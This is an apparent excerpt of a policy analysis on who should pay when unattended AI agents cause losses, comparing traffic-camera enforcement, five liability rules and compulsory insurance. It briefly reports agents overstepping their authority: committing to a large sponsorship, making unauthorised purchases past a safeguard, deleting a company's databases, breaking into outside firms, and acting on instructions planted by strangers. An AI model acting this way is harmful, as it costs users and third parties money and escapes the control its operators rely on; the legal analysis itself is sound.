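Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Evaluation of Speed Monitoring Systems* (2026) found more than 1.3 million unpaid speed-camera citations in the records it examined, worth about $54.7 million. The payment rate was lowest for the vehicles with the most citations:

| Vehicles | Share of citations paid |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 citations | 67% |
| 5 to 9 citations | 53% |
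| 10 to 19 citations | 41% |
| 20 or more citations | 23% |
| Registered in Maryland | 64% |
| Registered in Virginia | 26% |

The evaluators also identified 33 "super speeders", vehicles with at least 50 violations, at least 10% of them for going 30 mph or more over the limit. Only 5% of these vehicles' 2,636 enforceable citations had been paid or otherwise resolved.

Maryland can refuse to renew a vehicle's registration until the owner deals with unpaid citations. But in three local programmes, officials had not referred 37% of them to the state. Refusing renewal also fails if the owner drives without a valid registration. More than 18,000 vehicles received at least one new citation after their registration had expired, and about 250 received more than ten. Maryland can't refuse to renew the registration of a car from another state.

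A shell company would probably let an agent's owner avoid payment even more easily. The owner could buy each batch of tickets through a new company with no assets and abandon that company when the penalty arrived. Police can tow an unregistered car, but removing a shell company from a register would not stop the agent, because a new company could start another copy of it the next morning.

### When the camera or the reviewer is wrong

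Baltimore's speed cameras produced citations for cars that had not been speeding. In 2012, one camera recorded a car stopped at a red light as going 38 mph. The city shut its cameras down in 2013. In a review that the city had kept confidential, a consultant had found errors in more than 10% of the citations checked, far above the rate the city had publicly acknowledged.

It is hard to tell how often New York makes such mistakes. Owners contested about 3% of speed-camera notices in 2023, and judges cleared 14% of those who had a hearing. NYC DOT states that 99.7% of all notices ended in a guilty result, but that figure includes owners who didn't contest. Many people would pay $50 to avoid a hearing, even if they had done nothing wrong. The 14% isn't a fair estimate of the error rate either, because owners with good evidence are more likely to contest.

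Mistakes can also let speeders off. The New York City Comptroller examined 195 events that the camera contractor, Verra, rejected and found problems with 23 of them. In one case, Verra mistook a postal vehicle for an emergency vehicle. City staff rechecked every event that Verra accepted but could not view the ones it rejected, and Verra deleted the underlying data after 45 days. Similarly, a dispute with a contractor kept one local authority from supplying its data to Maryland's evaluators.

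For agents, the counterparts are a log that records the wrong account and a detector that mistakes a person for a program. Even an accurate detector can flag many innocent people if few customers break the rules. Suppose a seller has 100,000 customers, 1,000 of which are agents using false names. A detector that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 950 agents and 990 innocent customers, so a flag would justify a closer look but not a penalty.

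The accused firm may also need records that only its provider holds. If the provider deletes them after 45 days, a firm notified after two months could not show that the detector was wrong.

### Who gains from the fines

Between 2013 and 2023, Suffolk County, on Long Island, added a $30 administrative fee to its $50 red-light tickets. In 2024 appeal judges ruled that state law allowed only the $50 fine and a $25 charge for late payment. By August 2026 the county had agreed to a $57.5 million settlement, according to the Newsday editorial *Nassau should pay for ticket fee grab* (2026). Drivers can recover up to $36 for the fees.

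Neighbouring Nassau County charged $100 in extra fees and is still resisting refunds. Its lawyers argue that drivers paid voluntarily because they did not protest at the time. This is a weak excuse for keeping an unlawful fee, since few people would hire a lawyer over $100. Suffolk's drivers could sue together because a court had granted them class-action status, which a judge refused to grant Nassau's drivers.

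Critics often suspect that cameras exist mainly to raise money. The Fines and Fees Justice Center, which campaigns against such fines, argues in its *2025 Legislative Roundup Part 4* (2025) that safety suffers when revenue drives enforcement. It cites a 2025 Washington state law that raised the penalty for a first speed-camera violation from nothing to $125.

New York tries to avoid this suspicion by giving its contractor no share of the fines and paying the money into the city's general fund. Its transport department says this gives neither the contractor nor the agencies an incentive to issue more tickets. But a general budget can come to depend on fines too. In Nassau, the legislature's presiding officer, Howard Kopel, said refunds "would destroy the fiscal stability of the county". Between 2014 and 2023, New York's speed cameras brought in about $402 million more than they cost.

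Minneapolis has the opposite problem. Its speed camera pilot cost more than $955,900, and fines brought in only about 2% of that, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis sees citations drop after speed cameras installed at 5 intersections*. It is hard to argue that the city ran the pilot to make money, but taxpayers have to cover the difference. An agency funded by penalties on agents' owners might be tempted to count the firm's night of purchases as 400 violations when one would be enough. Paying the agency from a fixed budget would reduce that temptation.

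Flat fines also take a larger share of income from people who earn less. A $50 fine is 10% of a $500 weekly wage but 1% of a $5,000 one. New York adds $25 if the owner doesn't pay within 30 days. The city's transport department points out that car owners are richer than average. In the Bronx, 19% of households with incomes of $25,000 or less own a car, compared with 79% of those above $200,000. Fewer poor households therefore receive fines, but the fines are no easier to pay for those that do.

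Streetsblog USA (2022) reports that researchers recommended scaling fines to income or replacing the first fine with a warning or safety training. For agents, a flat penalty of $100 per account would similarly be harder on a hobbyist than on a large company. A penalty based on turnover would be fairer, but a shell company with no turnover would owe almost nothing, so the penalty would also have to depend on the owner's finances.

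## Which rule deals best with an unattended agent?

No traffic rule fits the 400 tickets perfectly, because the firm, an employee, a stranger or the model may have been behind them. A legislature could choose among five rules:

- Proven fault: a person or company pays only if somebody proves that it acted deliberately or carelessly.
- Deployer pays: the ticket firm pays whatever caused the purchases.
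- Records decide: the court presumes that the firm is responsible until its records point to somebody else.
- Provider pays: the company that hosts the agent pays, much as a robotaxi company answers for its cars.
- Registered entity pays: an agent may act only in the name of a registered company with assets or insurance, and that company pays.

For a small fine, making the deployer pay is good enough. For a sum as large as $70,000, combining rules works better than relying on one. An insured provider would compensate the seller immediately, and the records would be used to decide who ultimately bears the cost.

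### The same night under each rule

The comparison assumes that the authority and the seller have traced the agent, and that the new law lets the seller claim compensation for a purely financial loss. The firm and the provider can each pay $70,000, but the employee can't. Under the entity rule, the firm runs its agent through a subsidiary with $10,000 of its own and a $100,000 insurance policy that covers compensation but not penalties.

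If the firm ordered the false names, it should end up paying under every rule, but the claimant has more to prove under some than others.

| Rule | Who faces the claim | What the claimant must prove | Who ends up paying | Does the seller recover $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven fault | The firm | The order to use false names | The firm | Yes, if evidence of the order survives |
| Deployer pays | The firm | Whose agent it was and what it did | The firm | Yes |
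| Records decide | The firm | Whose agent it was and what it did | The firm, because its log shows the order | Yes |
| Provider pays | The provider | Who hosted the agent and what it did | The firm, if the provider recovers the money | Yes |
| Entity pays | The subsidiary | Which entity the agent acted for and what it did | The firm, if a court looks past the subsidiary | Perhaps, because insurers rarely cover deliberate wrongs |

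If an employee used the agent for private gain, the person most to blame has too little money.

| Rule | Who faces the claim | What the claimant must prove | Who ends up paying | Does the seller recover $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven fault | The employee, and perhaps the firm | The employee's order, or the firm's careless control of access | The employee in part, or the firm | Only if the firm was careless |
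| Deployer pays | The firm | Whose agent it was and what it did | The firm, which can sue the employee | Yes |
| Records decide | The firm, then the employee | After the firm produces the sign-in record, the same as for proven fault | The employee in part, or the firm | Only if the firm was careless |
| Provider pays | The provider | Who hosted the agent and what it did | The provider, or the firm under its contract | Yes |
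| Entity pays | The subsidiary | Which entity the agent acted for and what it did | The insurer, and the subsidiary for part of the penalty | Yes |

A stranger who plants an instruction will probably never pay, so each rule has to put the loss on somebody else.

| Rule | Who faces the claim | What the claimant must prove | Who ends up paying | Does the seller recover $30,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
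| Proven fault | The firm or the provider | A precaution that the company left out | The careless company, if there is one | Only if a company was careless |
| Deployer pays | The firm | Whose agent it was and what it did | The firm | Yes |
| Records decide | The firm | After the firm produces the planted text, a precaution it left out | The firm, if it was careless | Only if the firm was careless |
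| Provider pays | The provider | Who hosted the agent and what it did | The provider | Yes |
| Entity pays | The subsidiary | Which entity the agent acted for and what it did | The insurer, and the subsidiary for part of the penalty | Yes |

A fault in the model is the hardest cause to prove.

| Rule | Who faces the claim | What the claimant must prove | Who ends up paying | Does the seller recover $30,000? |
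|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven fault | The provider or the developer | Careless design or testing | The careless company, if the proof succeeds | Seldom |
| Deployer pays | The firm | Whose agent it was and what it did | The firm, because its contract limits what it can recover | Yes |
| Records decide | The firm, then the provider and developer | After the firm produces a clean log, careless design or testing | The provider or developer, if its own records are poor | Sometimes |
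| Provider pays | The provider | Who hosted the agent and what it did | The provider, perhaps with a share from the developer | Yes |
| Entity pays | The subsidiary | Which entity the agent acted for and what it did | The insurer, unless the policy excludes model failures | Only if the policy covers model failures |

The seller recovers in all four cases if either the deployer or the provider must pay. The records rule is better for finding who was responsible, but the seller bears the loss whenever the records show that nobody with money was responsible.

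### What a $500 safeguard is worth

Suppose the ticket firm's agent has a 2% chance each year of causing a night like this one, with a $70,000 loss. If the firm always has to pay, its expected loss is $1,400 a year. A limit on new accounts would cost $500 a year and halve the chance, cutting the firm's expected loss by $700. The firm would buy the limit and be $200 a year better off.

If the firm avoids paying half the time, perhaps by deleting its logs, its expected loss is only $700 and the limit saves $350, less than the $500 it costs. The limit is worth buying only if the firm expects to pay at least 71% of the time. At the 23% payment rate of Maryland's most heavily cited cars, the limit would save $161.

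A legislature could double the amounts to make up for the firms that escape. That would restore the $700 saving, but the firms that got caught would in effect pay for the others, and a ten-person firm might go bankrupt first. Larger amounts also have no effect on a company that couldn't pay the original ones. If the agent operates through a company with $500 in the bank, the expected loss is $10 a year and the limit saves $5.

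More than half of the $700 saving comes from the penalty. The limit reduces the seller's expected loss by only $300 a year, which is less than the limit costs. A court that counted only the seller's loss might decide that the firm did not need the limit under the Hand formula, negligence law's comparison of cost and harm. A penalty makes sense here if false accounts also hurt people who don't sue, such as fans who couldn't get a ticket.

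The formula needs a probability, and Mukherjee and Chang suggest taking it from an AI system's own risk assessments. Those assessments would be better than guesses only if somebody had checked them against real incidents.

A fault rule can create a stronger incentive than the other rules if everybody knows which precaution the law requires. If a statute required an account limit, a firm that bought one would have taken reasonable care and would owe nothing. The limit would then be worth up to $1,400 to the firm, which would buy it even if claimants could prove fault only 36% of the time. But the firm would have no reason to buy safeguards that a court wouldn't demand.

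Suppose instead that the provider pays, and it hosts agents for 1,000 firms with the same risk. Its expected loss is $1.4 million a year. Building an account limit into the service for $100,000 a year would save it $700,000 in losses, or $350,000 if it escapes liability half the time. It would build the limit if it expected to pay in at least one case in seven. The firms would have to spend $500,000 in total for the same protection. The provider's advantage is that it builds the limit only once. If the limit cost $500 per customer, the provider would face the same choice as a single firm.

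Those figures assume about 20 separate incidents a year. If all 1,000 agents share one fault, there might be no incident for decades and then 1,000 in one night, costing $70 million. The average yearly loss is the same, but a provider with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, so its own expected loss is $100,000 a year. The $100,000 limit would save it only $50,000. The provider rule can deal with this kind of failure only if the provider has insurance or large reserves.

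### Where each rule is weakest

The five rules do well on different standards:

| Rule | Accuracy | Cost of proof | Fairness to those without control | Prospects in an American court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proven fault | Good if the evidence survives | High | Good for careful firms, poor for victims | Safe |
| Deployer pays | Poor when a stranger or the model was the cause | Low | Poor for careful firms | Good for small fines, as in *Idris*; doubtful for $40,000 |
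| Records decide | As good as the logs | Moderate | Good for firms whose software keeps logs | Good if the firm only has to produce evidence |
| Provider pays | Good for model faults, poor for a customer's orders | Low at first, higher when the provider seeks repayment | Mixed, because the provider doesn't choose the task | Probably good for compensation |
| Entity pays | Poor, because the cause makes no difference | Low once the entity is on a register | Good for owners, but victims depend on the cover | Probably good as a condition of running an agent |

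The accuracy of a fault rule depends on the people who apply it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave 199 Americans written cases of accidental harm involving generative AI and asked them to divide the fault as jurors would. In the first round, 36% gave some of it to the AI system. The researchers then explained that an AI system can't bear legal fault and asked for a new division. Part of the AI's share moved to the victim or the person using the AI in 27% to 73% of the responses that had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers measured the shift.

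Real jurors see more evidence and discuss it with each other, so these figures may not carry over to trials. But even a small shift can decide a case. Haykel (2025) points out in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* that in four states and the District of Columbia, a victim who is 1% at fault for an accident recovers nothing.

Relying on fault may also reward neglect. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. The best reply is that failing to control an agent can itself be careless. This is convincing when there is an obvious precaution, such as a spending limit, but less so when nobody has agreed what careful use involves.

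Making the deployer pay can be harsh on someone who chose only the goal. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes how Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay that, but eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares users like him to people who hire independent contractors and are not normally liable for the contractors' methods.

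The comparison to a human contractor is fair to the user but less helpful to the victim, because a contractor can pay damages and an AI agent can't. Yao would often hold the company that built or supplied the agent liable for letting it make large commitments without asking. If no such company can pay, it still seems fairer to make the deployer, who chose to run the agent, pay than to leave the loss with a seller who had no say.

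The records rule depends on evidence that may disappear. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that a planted instruction may sit on an outside web page that later changes or vanishes. An agent can preserve this evidence by saving each page as it reads it. Yao would also let courts hold missing or selective logs against whoever controlled the logging. On a hosted service, the provider often controls it, so the firm would not be penalized for the provider's failure to keep proper logs. Neither measure would expose a firm that planted the instruction itself.

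Even a complete log may not settle a dispute between companies. According to Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, a business may blame the developer, and the developer may reply that the business set the agent up wrongly. The records rule must also stay within the limits of *Tupper* and *Moline Acres*, so it should presume only that the firm left out an ordinary precaution, and require the firm to offer only some evidence in reply.

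Haykel argues on economic grounds that the law should hold liable whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, which is often the developer rather than the deployer. The same reasoning supports holding the provider liable where it controls the safeguards. But if deployers never paid for harm, they would have less reason to give lawful instructions, and careful customers would pay higher prices because of reckless ones.

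A provider can reduce both problems by closing risky accounts and recovering money from customers who misuse the service. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests a sensible division of responsibility. The provider would be responsible for acts outside the agent's permission and for missing logs, and the account holder for fraudulent instructions. Somebody would still need the records to tell these cases apart, but the seller would not have to wait for that to be settled.

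The entity rule encourages owners to avoid liability by operating through a company with almost no assets. Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability for A-corps, partly because it would encourage people to register. They reply that owners can still lose everything they put in, and they would accept wider liability if experience showed a need for it. That reply is weak when the owners have put in only $500. The rule needs a minimum level of assets or insurance from the start.

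### How compulsory insurance would work

Compulsory insurance for agents could work like car insurance. Before an agent could spend money or open accounts, its provider or deployer would have to hold a policy that covers at least a set amount, such as $100,000. A registry or the ticket seller could check the insurance certificate. After the 400 purchases, the seller would claim its $30,000 from the insurer, which would pay and then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

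How the insurer prices the policy determines whether insurance also makes agents safer. At a 2% yearly chance, the insurer's expected cost for the seller's loss is $600 a year, or $300 if the firm has the account limit. If the insurer passes on that difference, the limit saves the firm $300 in premiums and $400 in expected penalties, again $700 in total. If the insurer charges every firm the same, the limit saves the firm only $400, less than the $500 it costs. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

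An insurer therefore needs to know how each agent behaves. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes pricing the risk from records of what agents do. Trout and colleagues want insurers to test agents regularly and work with model companies that can see, for example, whether a customer has switched off content filters. This would help insurers set better prices, but it would also show them a good deal about their customers' business.

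Deliberate wrongs need a special rule. If the firm ordered the false names, an ordinary liability policy would probably not pay. The law could require the insurer to pay the seller anyway and then recover the money from the firm, as British law often requires of car insurers.

Compulsory insurance has been proposed several times. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) recommended it for certain uses of AI, together with strict liability for some harms. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might need insurance or a bond before certification.

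Trout (2025) is more cautious in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finding that insurers do less to improve safety when the risks are small, because liability and market pressure already encourage care. Trout would rather require insurance only for catastrophic risks from a few major AI developers than extend the requirement to routine losses. On that view, compulsory cover for a loss like the ticket seller's would mainly ensure that victims get paid, which is still a good reason to require it when the company responsible may have no money.

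### What insurers offer

Many firms may already have some cover without knowing it, because older policies never mention AI and so don't exclude it. Insurers call this "silent coverage". Trout and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which arranges insurance for agents, and several co-authors work for insurers.

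That accidental cover is shrinking. Since January 2026, standard forms have let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* that by November the exclusions were spreading to professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked theirs. In *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), Erin Kenneally, whose company plans to supply risk data to insurers, said most companies had not bought a separate AI policy.

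Such policies exist. In July 2025 AIUC offered a package of safety standards, independent audits and insurance, with prices that depended on the agent's safety (Fortune, 2025). Armilla AI (2026) announced cover of up to $25 million per organisation in January 2026, and Trout and colleagues found limits of up to $50 million on the market. For a firm the size of the ticket reseller, IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses* describes a policy that covers lawsuits over the use of AI. A start-up called Harbor raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026).

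It isn't always clear which insurance policy should pay. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the databases of a company called PocketOS in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* points out that the loss involved no attack or malware, which people usually buy cyber insurance to cover. After agents broke into outside companies that summer, the insurers MSIG, QBE and Beazley began reviewing whether a rogue agent counts as a cyber criminal under their policies, according to Cyber Daily's *Cyber insurers change policies to cover rogue AI agents* (2026).

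Trout and colleagues recommend that insurance exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so one fault could produce thousands of claims at once. The exclusion would protect the insurer but leave the ticket firm without cover for the losses it had the least control over.

The exclusion would also give the firm a reason not to keep good records. Under the records rule, a log that points to the model helps the firm avoid the penalty, but under the exclusion the same log could let the insurer refuse to pay. A compulsory scheme should therefore bar insurers from using the exclusion against victims. The extra risk would probably have to go to a shared pool or a government backstop, because a single insurer might not survive thousands of claims in one night.

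### Firms and small fines

If the total fine for one night is capped at $1,000 and the chance of incurring it is 2% a year, the expected cost is at most $20 a year. No liability rule can make a $500 safeguard worth buying to avoid that cost, so a fine this small is useful mainly as a warning.

The authority should choose the rule that is cheapest to apply and make the deployer pay, because an official who spent a day studying logs would cost more than many of the fines. A promptly reported hijacking should still be a defence.

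### Firms and large losses

The cost of examining records is easier to justify when $70,000 is at stake. It also makes sense to separate the seller's compensation from the penalty, because the seller needs to be paid no matter who was at fault. The provider's insurer could pay the $30,000 first and recover it later. Haykel describes a similar arrangement for US oil spills, in which an industry-financed fund can pay victims and then pursue the companies responsible.

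The authority would apply the records rule to the $40,000 penalty. A firm that ordered the false names would pay the penalty and repay the insurer. If an employee or a stranger was behind the purchases, the firm would owe money only if it had failed to take an ordinary precaution. If the fault lay in the model, the insurer would cover the compensation unless it could recover the money from the developer, and any penalty would depend on what the provider and developer had failed to do.

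Customers would pay for this through higher prices. With the invented figures, covering the seller's loss would cost $600 a year per customer, or $300 if the provider built in the account limit. The $300 would add $25 a month to a $200 service, before the insurer's own costs. Nobody yet has enough data on agents to say whether 2% is a realistic risk, so real prices could be much higher or lower.

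### Private users

A private user usually has less money than a firm, no technical staff and little idea of what an agent might do. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of the journalist Geoffrey Fowler's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard against such purchases. Haykel uses the case to show that harm can occur even when the developer has tried to prevent it. If a private user's agent breaks a minor rule, the user should get a warning the first time and a small fixed fine after that.

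For large losses, private users should pay only if they ordered the harmful act or were clearly careless. Yao offers a practical test for this. Before an agent makes a large payment or does something that can't be undone, it should describe the act and ask for approval. A user who approves the act, or knowingly switches off that check after a specific warning, should bear some responsibility. If the agent never asked, the provider should pay. Under that test, Heyneman would have had a good case against the company that supplied his agent, unless he had given the agent general authority to spend.

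This doesn't work for somebody who runs a free agent at home, because there is no hosting company to charge. Such agents are popular. Li reports in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that by March 2026 more than 260,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had marked one of them, OpenClaw, as a favourite. The person running the agent controls both the task and the settings, so holding them liable for carelessness is reasonable. But many couldn't pay for a large loss, and compulsory insurance would be hard to enforce when nobody knows the agent exists.

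Haykel discusses a no-fault fund that would pay victims without deciding who was responsible. If joining were voluntary, the safest companies might stay out to avoid paying for others' mistakes, and those that joined might take less care. A compulsory levy on model developers and hosting companies would prevent them from opting out, but it would make them pay for agents they don't control. Without such a fund, somebody harmed by an uninsured hobbyist's agent may win in court and still receive nothing.
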